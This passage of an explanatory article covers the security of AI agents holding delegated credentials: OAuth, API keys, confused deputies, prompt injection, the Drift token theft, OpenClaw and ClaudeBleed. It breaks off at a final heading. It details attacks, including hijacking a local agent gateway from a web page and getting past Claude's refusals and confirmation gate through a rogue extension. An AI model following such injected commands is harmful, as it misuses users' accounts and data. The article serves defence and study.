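# Security of AI agents with standing privileges and delegated authority

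## How an AI agent holds and uses another party's authority

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a mail service, a web browser, a database or a command line. Most of these tools have access controls, so the agent needs permissions that belong to the person or company it works for. Some of these are standing privileges, which stay in force even when no task needs them. Holding another party's permissions creates a security problem that predates AI. Someone with no right to read a mailbox or move money may be able to make the agent do it with the owner's permissions, and the request will look valid to the service that receives it.

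*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between models and tools. A growing share of those tools take actions.

### Where the credentials sit

An agent runs in a loop. At each step, as Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe it, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, reasons about what to do next and executes a tool call, which is a request that makes some outside system read, write, send or run something. They write the choice of action as

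a_t ~ f(· | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t)

where f is the language model, p the user's prompt, Tr the record of earlier actions and their results, and M a memory that persists between sessions. The tilde means that the action is a sample from a probability distribution, so the same inputs can produce a different action on another run.

When a user asks an assistant to summarise the invoices in an inbox, the model produces a structured request to search the mailbox. The program around the model, usually called the host or runtime, attaches a credential to the request and sends it to the mail server. The runtime then adds the returned messages to the model's input, and the model chooses whether to open an attachment, search further or write the summary.

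The agent's credential normally sits in the runtime, outside the text that the model processes. This makes it harder for the model to leak the credential in an answer, but does little to prevent misuse. The runtime will attach the credential to any well-formed request from the model, regardless of what led the model to make it.

### Four ways to get authority

The simplest credential is an API key, a secret string that a service issues to an account holder and that the runtime sends with every request. It is a bearer token, meaning that anyone who holds it can use it without proving who they are. Surapani and colleagues point out that a service receiving such a key cannot tell whether a request came from the intended agent, came from a compromised runtime, or was induced by someone else's text. Keys also tend to give access to a whole account, and they stay valid until someone revokes them.

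OAuth is the standard way for a person to give an application limited access to an account elsewhere. Before OAuth, people gave the application their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this: the application had to store the password, typically in clear text, it got far more access than it needed, and the owner could cut off one application only by changing the password for all of them. OAuth separates the owner of the data from the application (the "client") and adds an authorisation server that each deals with independently. In the paper's example, a user wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in to an authorisation server trusted by the photo site and approves the request there. The server then issues an access token, which the printing service presents to the photo site without ever receiving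 her password.

An access token grants specific kinds of access, called its scope, for a specific period. When it expires, the client can present a refresh token to the authorisation server and receive a new access token of the same or narrower scope. Issuing refresh tokens is optional, but an agent that has one can keep working long after the user has closed the consent screen. Theft of these tokens is one danger, but scopes also limit a legitimate holder only coarsely. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a scope named email.send, which does not specify the recipient, the content or the task. Similarly, if the mail service offers only a scope for the whole mailbox, the invoice assistant cannot be allowed to read invoices without being allowed to read every other message.

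An agent can also operate a browser where the user is already logged in. At login, a website typically gives the browser a cookie containing a session identifier, which the browser sends with each later request so the site can look up whose session it is. The site shows no consent screen for the agent and usually has no separate scope for it, so the agent can do roughly what the user could do by clicking.

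In the last arrangement, the agent uses no special credential. It runs on the user's computer under the user's own operating-system account, so it can open the files that the user can open, which may include stored API keys. The same is true of the programs that supply its tools. Bühler and colleagues, cited by Surapani and colleagues, found that Model Context Protocol servers frequently run with broad access to the machines that host them.

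### Identity, permission and the order of principals

Authentication and authorisation are easy to confuse, partly because one login screen often does both. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder define authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting a principal access to certain information. A mail server can correctly verify that a request came from the assistant the user connected last week without establishing whether the user wanted this particular message sent. Surapani and colleagues likewise treat the model's choice to call a tool as a proposal, which a component outside the model must allow or refuse. That component is called a policy enforcement point.

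A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority an action draws on. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals around an agent in five layers. The user is at the top, as the source of legitimate authority. The second layer is the operator, the organisation that configures the agent, selects its tools and supplies credentials. The operator's policy may forbid something the user asks for. The third layer is the main agent (the "orchestrator"), which interprets the task and divides it among sub-agents. The sub-agents are the fourth layer and may have their own memories and credentials. Tools are at the bottom. Authority should pass down through the layers and only shrink on the way, a rule called attenuation. The layers describe who answers to whom, but a real system may branch or pass work sideways between agents.

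For the invoice assistant, the user is an employee and the operator is her company. The assistant is the main agent, a finance program that can prepare payments is a sub-agent, and the mailbox and payment service are tools.

The mailbox in this list is both a resource the agent has been granted permission to access and a source of text that anyone who knows the address can add to. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep two separate maps of an agent system. One traces authority from the person who granted it to the program that uses it, and the other traces content from its origin to the places it can flow. The mailbox appears on both. A sound decision about a tool call also needs both maps, because it has to establish whether the permission exists and whether the text that prompted the call should be allowed to trigger it.

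### Hardy's compiler

The classic account of borrowed authority going wrong, *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), does not involve AI. It recounts what Hardy calls "a nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, named FORT, in a system directory named SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues had also set up the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and store them in a file named STAT in the same directory. Ordinary customers had no right to write there, so the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write to files in its own directory.

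That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file named BILL. A customer learned the name and entered it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler requested that the operating system open the file for writing. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had its licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds that none works. The compiler can't refuse to write into other directories, because customers legitimately want output there. Refusing to write to SYSX would block people who have proper access to it, and the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing only the name BILL would protect that file but leave any other sensitive file exposed. The output code was correct when the programmers wrote it and, in Hardy's diagnosis, became wrong when the staff added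 the licence.

The problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources and could not specify which to use for a given file. It had the customer's authority for writing the customer's output, and the licence for writing statistics. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred a design in which programs hold capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify an object and authorise its use. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the customer would supply another for the output file. A customer with no right to BILL could not supply a capability for it.

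A confused deputy, then, is a privileged program that someone induces to use its own authority for a party that lacks it. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, states the condition formally. Let O be the set of operations and R the set of resources. A privilege is a pair (o, r), such as (write, BILL), and Priv(p) is the set of privileges that principal p holds. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

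1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U)
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D)
3. U sends a request to D
4. as a consequence of that request, D executes (o, r)

The four conditions don't depend on compilers or files. Read literally, though, they also cover the compiler's ordinary write to STAT. The customer has no right to that file either, the compiler does, and the customer's command to run the compiler causes the write. The harmless case differs from the harmful one in who named the file, and Gallo later refines the definition to include designation, the naming of the target.

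### Ambient authority and two older principles

The licence at Tymshare is an example of ambient authority, which a program applies automatically to any request, without the request naming the permission it uses. Browser cookies work the same way. Barth (2011) warns in *HTTP State Management Mechanism* that one website can use a redirect or a form to make a browser send a request to another, and that the browser will attach the user's cookie for the second site even though the first has never seen it. An attacker can therefore choose where the request goes and have it carry the user's authority. An agent's runtime does much the same when it attaches the mailbox credential to whatever request the model produces.

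Saltzer and Schroeder set out two design principles that apply directly to an agent using another party's authority. Under least privilege, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. Under complete mediation, the system should check that every access to every object is authorized. This requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and designers should be skeptical of any shortcut that reuses the result of an old check.

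Tymshare's system checked the compiler's request to open BILL and allowed it because the compiler had the licence. The system could not tell on whose behalf the compiler was asking. Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but the deputy can still misuse the permissions it has. A licence for STAT alone would have protected BILL, but a customer could still have named STAT as the debugging file and wiped out the statistics, which Hardy notes also need protection.

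### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the agent's counterpart to the customer's file name. It is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction. An earlier definition, by Liu and colleagues, counted any data that contains a prompt as an attack. Siu and colleagues object that this ignores who wrote the prompt and what the user wanted. If the user emails herself a list of chores and tells the assistant to work through it, the instructions in that email are legitimate. Blocking every command found in an email would break this task, but with no filtering, anyone who emailed her could give the assistant instructions.

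Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection as an agent following instructions from an unauthorised source and, as a result, taking an action that does not serve the user's task. They define direct prompt injection as an authorised user entering a prompt that conflicts with higher-ranking instructions, such as the operator's. These definitions are more precise than the older one, but they are hard to apply while an agent is running, because someone has to work out which piece of text caused a given action and a neural network keeps no explicit record of that. They present their tests as a specification of what a defence would need to determine, and don't claim that anyone can compute it perfectly.

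Surapani and colleagues see the confused deputy problem recurring in AI agents, with three differences from Hardy's case. One is that an agent's decision is probabilistic and depends on the surrounding text. Hardy's compiler would overwrite the file BILL every time it was given that name, and a programmer could find out why by reading the code. An agent may ignore a hostile message on one run and follow it on the next, so a clean test result is weaker evidence than it would be for a compiler.

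The invoice assistant also draws its authority from more parties than Hardy's compiler, which had two sources of authority under a single operating system. The assistant uses the employee's mail permission, the company's credentials and whatever authority the finance sub-agent holds. Each outside service may see only the credential it receives.

The hostile request arrives as content, in this case a paragraph in an email. Tymshare's culprit was a customer who ran a command and typed a name into a field meant for names. The sender of an invoice needs no account with the company and runs nothing. The message waits in the inbox until the employee asks for her summary, and the runtime then puts the sender's words in the model's context alongside hers. In Gallo's terms, the sender is U, who has no right to move the company's money. If the assistant can only read mail, the paragraph can do little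 more than spoil the summary. But this assistant can also pass work to a finance sub-agent, so the outcome depends on whether the original task's read-only limit still applies to the delegated work.

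## Long-lived credentials and always-on sessions

So far the invoice assistant has worked only when the employee asked for a summary. Suppose she wants the summary ready at seven every morning. The assistant has to open her mailbox while she is asleep and nobody can log in or click through a consent screen, and yesterday's access token has expired. The usual solution is to give the assistant a permission that lasts overnight.

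Other standing privileges come about in much the same way. A four-hour job would stop partway if each login lasted one hour, and an assistant that made people sign in to their mail, calendar and accounting software every morning would save them little work. But the permission then also exists when no task needs it. A thief who copies the credential can use it from another computer for as long as it stays valid. Someone who hides an instruction in an email can count on the agent still having the permission whenever it reads that email.

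### What each arrangement leaves open

The runtime uses a refresh token to get a new access token at seven and read the mail. Anyone who steals the refresh token can try the same. Some applications must also send their own secret to the authorisation server, so the thief would need that too, but the runtime uses both and may well store them in the same place. The employee sees no sign that access continues.

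An API key needs no renewal. According to @IT's Japanese article *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, Fisher (2026) warns in *Back to the Future*, a post for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that long-lived keys can end up in plain text in configuration files and logs. An agent may also find credentials left in its environment that nobody meant it to have, and use them to widen its access.

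An agent in a logged-in browser has no credential of its own, so the website records its clicks as the user's. @IT reports that NIST objects to agents borrowing people's credentials because it becomes hard to establish who carried out an action. For a payment or the release of a medical record, that is a legal problem as well as a security one. To cut off the agent at the website's end, the user usually has to end the session she is using herself.

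A background service, such as the gateway of the open-source personal agent OpenClaw, is a program that keeps running after the user closes the window and waits for a timer or a message. It may hold all the other credentials ready for use. It also keeps its command channels open, meaning any paths by which input can cause the agent to act, whether or not the designer intended them. If a program other than the user's own can reach the service, it may be able to start work when nobody is watching.

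### How long a stolen token works

The following example is arithmetic with assumed values. An access token lasts for L hours, and a thief copies it when it is already a hours old. The usable window is

W = L − a

For a one-hour token, that is one hour at most, and half an hour on average if the theft comes at a random moment.

A refresh token that stays valid until someone revokes it has a window of

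W = t_revoked − t_stolen

The token's lifetime no longer appears in the formula, so how long the thief has access depends on how quickly the owner notices. If that takes 12 days, the thief has 12 × 24 = 288 hours. The thief may get up to one more hour if a service still accepts access tokens issued before the revocation.

Software can do a lot in one hour. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) notes that autonomous agents can issue thousands of API calls per hour without human oversight, and a thief's script can be just as fast. At an assumed 2,000 calls an hour, the one-hour token allows 2,000 calls and the refresh token allows 576,000.

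### How connections combine

An agent that can read from and write to n services can move data from any one of them to any of the other n − 1, which creates n(n − 1) cross-service paths. An agent connected to mail, a calendar, file storage, a customer database and a chat tool therefore has 5 × 4 = 20 paths, and adding a sixth service raises the total to 6 × 5 = 30. This calculation counts only direct transfers.

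A path from the customer database to mail could carry client records out of the company. The reverse path could let the sender of an email change those records, if the agent follows instructions in the email. The 20 paths are not equally dangerous, since an outsider gains little from a transfer between two services that outsiders can neither read nor write to. But the owner has to consider all of them, and the consent screens don't show her the combinations because they appear one service at a time.

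The count depends heavily on write permission. If the agent can read all five services but write to only one, four paths remain. The formula can also undercount the paths, because the data in one service sometimes includes a password for another service that the agent was never connected to.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025 an attacker used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data belonging to customers of Salesloft, a sales software company. The tokens came from Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, which companies put on their websites and connect to other services, notably Salesforce, where they keep client records. This was credential theft, and the attacker did not manipulate a model.

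According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, downloaded material from several code repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and obtained the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.

In September CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into GitHub or reached AWS. A later summary on the Trust Center partly explains this. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated, found that the attacker had used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens to look for secrets and had copied code, along with secrets stored as environment variables (settings that a program reads from the system around it). *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), an analysis by the security firm SpecterOps, says the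 attacker could move from GitHub to AWS because Salesloft kept deployment secrets in GitHub.

In Google's account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) date the use of the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems, with queries covering accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. The attacker then searched the data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data platform. Google judged that the attacker's main purpose was to harvest these credentials.

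Salesloft at first believed that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them on 9 August to read mail in "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. The attacker could reach only accounts set up to work with Drift, not other mailboxes at the same companies. Google then advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

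The number of victims is uncertain. Google's post gives no total, but its threat intelligence group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, some of which may have lost nothing. In September The Hacker News counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact, which leaves out any victims that did not disclose one. One confirmed victim, the security company Palo Alto Networks, put the number in the hundreds. Its *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) describes the company's own loss as mostly business contact details, internal sales account information and basic case data. Sophos (2025), another security firm, considered the risk to its customers' data significantly lower because it used Drift without a direct link to Salesforce.

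Cutting off access took several steps. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active access and refresh tokens for Drift, 12 days after the first known use. Google later revoked the tokens for the email integration and disabled the connection. Salesloft also replaced the client keys it managed centrally, which invalidated the affected OAuth tokens, and took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves, one service at a time.

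Customers had decided to trust Drift, but the failure occurred when each Salesforce system accepted a token as sufficient evidence that Drift was calling. SpecterOps adds that most customers probably saw Drift as an approved app and never considered that they were also trusting Salesloft's cloud. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of internet addresses. Many of the addresses that Larsen and colleagues list for the attacker were exits from Tor, a network that hides where traffic originates. A rule that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's addresses would have blocked the requests from Tor, but not requests that an attacker sent from inside Drift's own environment.

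### Who can call an MCP server

Some services require no credential. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an AI application calls tools supplied by separate programs called MCP servers. Some servers run on the user's computer, while others are remote and may have access to the user's online accounts.

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how remote servers authenticate their callers. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-facing systems, and sent each the opening message of an MCP session. They kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one that should not have been included.

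Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without authentication. Another 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29%) relied on a static token or API key. Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the first figure probably overstates the risk. One, however, exposed a company's internal customer database. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The server used its own database access for every request without checking who sent it, an example of ambient authority.

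The second half of the study examined OAuth more closely, using servers with dynamic client registration, which lets a new application register itself automatically. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised this feature, and 119 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, failed connections and servers behind strict company controls. They recorded the traffic between each server and a coding assistant, reconstructed the login from first request to token, and tested whether the server would accept altered requests. They checked the tool's 379 alerts by hand and confirmed 325. The testers used their own accounts and did not take over anyone else's.

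All 119 servers had at least one confirmed flaw. The most common, found in 114 of them, was to let anyone anonymously register any return address and then trust it. After a user approves access, an OAuth server sends a one-time code to the application's registered address, and the application exchanges the code for a token. An attacker could therefore register their own address, persuade a user to approve the request, and receive the code.

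Two other weaknesses make this easier. In 81 servers, the researchers could omit or weaken PKCE, a check that ties the code to the application that began the login. In 72, the consent page did not show the return address, so even a careful user could not have noticed it.

The 119 servers make up about 5% of the OAuth group, and the selection included only servers with the feature that produced the most common flaw. The result cannot be extended to servers that register applications by hand, or to private ones that the search engines do not find. Like Drift, 81 of the 119 tested servers (not necessarily the same 81) obtain access to an outside service on the user's behalf. An MCP server for the note-taking service Notion, for example, obtains a Notion token for each user who connects. A thief who broke into such a server might find tokens for many people's accounts, as happened at Salesloft.

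### Expiry, rotation and revocation

NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published final guidance on protecting tokens on 15 September 2026. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the guidance, access and identity tokens should last no more than an hour, and services must reject them afterwards. A thief who finds last week's access tokens in a log or backup then cannot use them. But a thief can still do a lot within an hour. One of the queries that Google published from the Drift theft was written to retrieve up to 10,000 support cases at once. Short-lived access tokens also give little protection if the thief has the refresh token and can keep getting new ones.

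Expiry also does not stop someone who can forge tokens. An issuer signs its tokens with a secret key, and anyone with that key can make new ones. The guidance responds partly to a case in which foreign actors forged tokens with an exposed signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. It therefore calls for rotation, which means regularly replacing a secret so that old copies stop working. High-impact systems should replace their signing keys at least every 90 days, and all others within a year.

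Refresh tokens can rotate too. Hardt's OAuth specification describes a scheme where the authorisation server issues a new refresh token at each renewal and cancels the old one. If a thief and the real agent both hold a copy, one of them will eventually present the cancelled token and alert the server. This works only if the real agent is still renewing. If a company has stopped using an integration without disconnecting it, only the thief renews, so nobody presents a cancelled token. Rotation also fails while the attacker still has access to the system that receives the new secrets.

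Revocation cancels a credential before it expires, but somebody has to know to do it, and it may not take effect everywhere at once. A service can check each token with the issuer, or it can verify the signature and expiry date itself, which is faster but doesn't detect cancellations. A cancelled token can then keep working until it expires, so a short lifetime limits the delay. Revocation is harder still when an agent has passed its authority on to several others. It also does nothing about data that the attacker has already copied, which is why Google told Drift's customers to search their own records for passwords and keys and replace those as well.

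The guidance is voluntary and covers agents only in part. Mascellino writes that it applies to the signed tokens agents use but not to the wider risks of agent access, for which NIST and CISA are still developing guidelines. According to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026), the guidance's main scope excludes systems that don't use tokens signed with asymmetric cryptography. That seems to leave out ordinary API keys, although they stay valid the longest.

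NIST's posts on agents address those keys more directly. @IT reports that NIST favours short-lived credentials and permissions, no wider than necessary, for agents that run only briefly. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October with a set of design principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes them as keeping an agent's access minimal, temporary and revocable, and adds that NIST acknowledges current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every principle. For the invoice assistant, this would mean replacing the overnight permission with one that starts shortly before seven and ends when the summary is done, perhaps from a broker that issues a credential for each task.

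### Tokens bound to their holder

The guidance also requires every token to have an audience field naming the service it is for. If the mail service checks this field, a thief can't use a stolen calendar token to access the mailbox, though anyone holding the token can still use it to access the calendar.

Sender binding addresses that remaining problem by tying a token to the program that received it. In Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the application creates a cryptographic key pair and keeps one key private. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request, the application signs a short proof with the private key, which the service checks against the fingerprint. Someone who has copied only the token cannot produce the proof. According to NIST, DPoP can mitigate many kinds of token theft.

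Mutual TLS achieves a similar result through the encrypted connection. Normally only the server proves its identity with a certificate. With mutual TLS the client does too, and a token bound to the client's certificate works only over a connection authenticated with that certificate.

How much either method would have helped Drift's customers would have depended on where Salesloft kept the private keys. If the keys had been in the AWS environment with the tokens, the attacker could have copied both. If they had been in hardware that signs requests but never releases the key, the stolen tokens would not have worked from a Tor address, and the attacker would have had to work from inside Drift's systems.

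Binding a token to a program is only as reliable as the method for identifying the program. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, tested this limit on a small authorisation system they built. A stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim program's identity. The authors are from a company that sells agent security, but this result counts against their own design, and they had stated the assumption behind it in advance.

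They also treat token theft and the confused deputy as separate threats, because a confused deputy is an authorised agent whose authority is put to the wrong use. Suppose the paragraph in the supplier's invoice leads the assistant to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. Sender binding does not stop the request, because it comes from the assistant's own machine and the runtime attaches the correct token and signs the request with the correct private key.

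## How web pages and browser extensions can command an agent

An employee whose assistant summarises invoices every morning may give it orders by messaging it from her phone, typing into a browser dashboard or setting a timer. Each of these is a command channel, and the assistant needs a way to tell whether an order is really hers. In several cases that researchers disclosed between October 2025 and November 2026, the agent relied on where the message came from, such as the same computer, a trusted website or a logged-in account. An outsider who could send messages from the same place could then use the agent's permissions.

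### A local port that websites could reach

The OpenClaw agent runs on the user's computer and connects to their messaging apps, calendar, files and development tools. Peter Steinberger released it in January 2026. Luz (2026) reports in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* that its GitHub stars rose from 9,000 to more than 100,000 in five days. Luz leads research at Oasis Security, which sells software for controlling what agents can access. In February 2026, the company disclosed a way to take over OpenClaw.

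The attack went through OpenClaw's gateway. This background program manages conversations with the model, stores configuration (including API keys) and passes commands to "nodes", which are companion apps on the user's phone or other computers. Depending on the device, a node can run system commands, take screenshots or read contacts. By default the gateway accepts connections on port 18789 at 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, which a computer uses to refer to itself, so other machines can't connect to it directly.

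But a browser is also a program on that computer, and it runs code from every site the user visits. Browsers restrict this code with the same-origin policy. A page's origin is the combination of its protocol, host name and port. Under the policy, a script from one origin can't read data from another unless the other server sends headers that permit it. A malicious page therefore can't read the user's bank statement, even if the browser attaches her bank cookie to the page's request for it.

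The policy does not protect WebSockets in this way. A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so that both sides can send messages at any time. It begins as an ordinary web request in which the browser includes an Origin header naming the site whose script opened the connection. The browser relies on the server to reject connections from sites it doesn't trust, but according to Luz most WebSocket servers don't check the origin. A script on any page the user opened could therefore try to connect to her gateway.

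Browser makers had begun to restrict such connections, but coverage was patchy in early 2026. Chrome and Edge asked the user's permission before a public page made ordinary requests to a local address, but not yet before it opened a WebSocket. Firefox asked in both cases, though by default only for people who had set tracking protection to strict. Safari blocked the connection because it refuses unencrypted WebSockets from encrypted pages, even when they lead to the same computer.

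### Three checks that the gateway relaxed

A program that reached the gateway's port still had to declare what kind of client it was, register as a device, and supply a password or token before it could take over the agent. Each requirement had an exception that let the attacker through.

The gateway checked the Origin header only for clients that declared themselves to be the web dashboard or the web chat. It skipped the check for the command-line tool and the native apps, since these don't run in a browser. A script on a malicious page could therefore avoid the check by claiming to be the command-line tool. The browser still sent the malicious site's name in the header, which scripts on a page cannot alter, but the gateway ignored it. Rejecting every unfamiliar web origin, regardless of the declared client type, would have stopped the attack here.

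Registration normally requires the user to confirm that she trusts a new device. For connections from the loopback address, the gateway approved the device automatically without notifying her. The address was accurate, since her own browser had opened the connection, but it didn't identify whose code the browser was running.

The password was the last obstacle. The gateway normally allowed ten attempts in 60 seconds and then locked the client out for five minutes, but it exempted local connections and did not record their failed guesses. In Luz's tests, a browser script sustained more than 300 guesses a second, enough to try a list of 10,000 common passwords in about half a minute and a list of 100,000 in between five and six minutes. At ten guesses a minute, the shorter list would have taken almost 17 hours, and the user would have had to keep the malicious page open the whole time.

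Guessing at this speed works against passwords that people choose themselves, but users could instead protect the gateway with a long random token. At 300 guesses a second, a script would need roughly 15,000 years to try all 26¹⁰ (about 141 trillion) strings of even ten lower-case letters. The attack therefore mainly endangered people with guessable passwords, and Luz does not estimate how many OpenClaw users had one.

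The mistake behind these exceptions was to assume that only the user's own tools could connect from her computer. For those tools, each exception made some sense, because someone working at her own terminal doesn't want to confirm every local app or be locked out after a few typing errors.

### What the attacker could do

The password gave the script administrator permissions. It could send messages to the agent, read the replies and earlier conversations, and change the configuration. It could also add scheduled jobs, which would keep running after the user closed the malicious page. The gateway hid stored secrets from anyone who requested the configuration, but the attacker could still ask the agent to use the connected services without seeing the keys.

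*OpenClaw Vulnerability* (Luz, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a script on an unrelated website guessed the gateway's password, connected with full permissions and exchanged messages with the agent. The user saw no sign of it. Luz writes that for a developer with typical integrations, this amounts to a compromise of the whole workstation. Luz infers this from the permissions the script obtained, and the demonstration did not go that far. Paired devices still applied their own security policies to the commands they received, although the attacker could also change the policies for approving commands on those devices.

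The OpenClaw team rated the flaw high severity and released a fix, version 2026.2.25, less than 24 hours after receiving the report. Some press accounts identify the flaw as CVE-2026-25253, a number from the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Neither of Luz's reports includes a CVE number, so this label remains unconfirmed.

### The web page that gives the orders

An agent built into a browser often receives its commands through a web page. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, based on research by the company Forever Security. One part of the assistant runs in the browser, where it can see the screen, open files or click. The other part runs on the maker's servers and decides what to do. The browser part accepts commands only through a trusted page, such as perplexity.ai for Perplexity's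 Comet browser.

The maker controls what its servers send to that page, but the user's other browser extensions can change the page after it arrives. Extensions are small programs that users add to their browsers, and many, including ad blockers, work by altering pages. If one inserts a script into the trusted page, that script can send orders too.

A malicious extension is already a serious problem, so these attacks matter only if the agent gives the extension access it lacks. Chrome can limit an extension to certain sites through its permissions, and it keeps extensions away from the rest of the computer. An agent may have access to every site where the user is logged in, and perhaps to her files, so an extension that commands the agent gets that access too.

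Attackers do get such extensions installed. In *AiFrame*, Zargarov traced 30 Chrome extensions that posed as AI assistants to a single operation that had reached more than 260,000 users. The Chrome Web Store had given several of them its "Featured" label. The extensions loaded much of their behaviour from a remote server, so the operators could change what an extension did after the store had reviewed it. These extensions collected data and did not hijack agents, but they make it fairly plausible that an attacker could get an extension installed, which is the first step of the attacks below.

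### ClaudeBleed

Claude in Chrome is an Anthropic extension that lets Claude read pages and act in services where the user is logged in. AI Central's *Open Sesame!* reports more than seven million downloads of the extension. In May 2026, LayerX, a browser-security company that Akamai has acquired, disclosed a flaw called ClaudeBleed that let any other extension give Claude instructions.

A Chrome extension can list the websites allowed to send it messages, and Anthropic had listed claude.ai for Claude in Chrome. The extension trusted messages because they came from a page on that site. But a page can run scripts from several authors, including scripts inserted by other extensions, and Claude in Chrome could not identify which script had sent a message.

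LayerX built a test extension that declared no special permissions and contained a script for claude.ai. Chrome can run an extension's script separately from the page's own code or as part of the page. LayerX used the second option, so the script's messages looked as if they came from Anthropic's site. Claude in Chrome accepted one type of message that carried a prompt, and it forwarded any prompt sent this way to the model.

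The test extension faced several obstacles. Claude's answers appeared in a side panel that scripts on the page couldn't read, so LayerX had to judge success by the effects, such as a sent email. Claude also asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but LayerX found that a script could supply it. Claude consistently refused some requests, such as sharing a company's files with outsiders. LayerX got past this by changing the wording on the page so that the sharing control seemed to do something harmless.

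In LayerX's demonstrations, Claude shared a restricted Google Drive file with an outsider, sent an email for the attacker, and copied source code from a private GitHub repository. It also summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address, and deleted the sent message.

LayerX calls Claude a confused deputy in this attack, and the case meets Gallo's four conditions. The rogue extension had no permission to read the user's mail, but Claude did. The extension sent a request that caused Claude to read the mail. The ambient authority was the user's logged-in sessions, which Claude could use for any prompt that reached it.

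### The patch and the bypass

LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April 2026, when the current version was 1.0.69. Anthropic replied the next day that the report duplicated an earlier one and that it had already prepared a fix, which would remove the extension's handler for these messages. According to LayerX, version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept the handler and instead made Claude ask for the user's approval in the side panel before visiting, interacting with or summarising a page.

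The new gate blocked the original attack for users in Claude in Chrome's default mode, "Ask before acting". The side panel runs separately from web pages, and LayerX acknowledges that an extension without permissions could not press its buttons. But the attack still worked on users in the other mode, "Act without asking", which avoids constant confirmation requests.

LayerX then found a way to attack users in the default mode as well. A malicious extension could start a separate side-panel session that behaved as if the user had chosen "Act without asking", because Anthropic had not secured the way such sessions start. According to SecurityWeek's report on LayerX's findings, the user was neither notified of the switch nor asked to approve it.

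The newsletter AI Central reports that LayerX needed less than three hours to bypass the patch, but LayerX's own report says only "shortly after release". AI Central also dates the public disclosure to 7 May, one day after the patch, so the bypass must have come quickly even if the three-hour figure is wrong.

The patch limited what Claude would do with a message but did not restrict who could send one. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* describes a similar complaint from another company, Manifold Security, whose work involved forged clicks. In that case too, Anthropic restricted which requests the extension would accept but did not verify who made them.

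LayerX recommends that the page sign its messages, that the extension accept messages only from other extensions it knows, and that each approval apply to one specific action. Signing would help only if an attacker's script could not use the key. LayerX's script ran as part of the claude.ai page, so if the page's own code held the key or could request a signature, the script might be able to do the same. Drift's customers would have faced the same problem if Salesloft had stored signing keys beside the tokens. Accepting messages only from known extensions would be a stronger protection, but it would also block messages from the website, which Anthropic had deliberately allowed.

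### ThisBash

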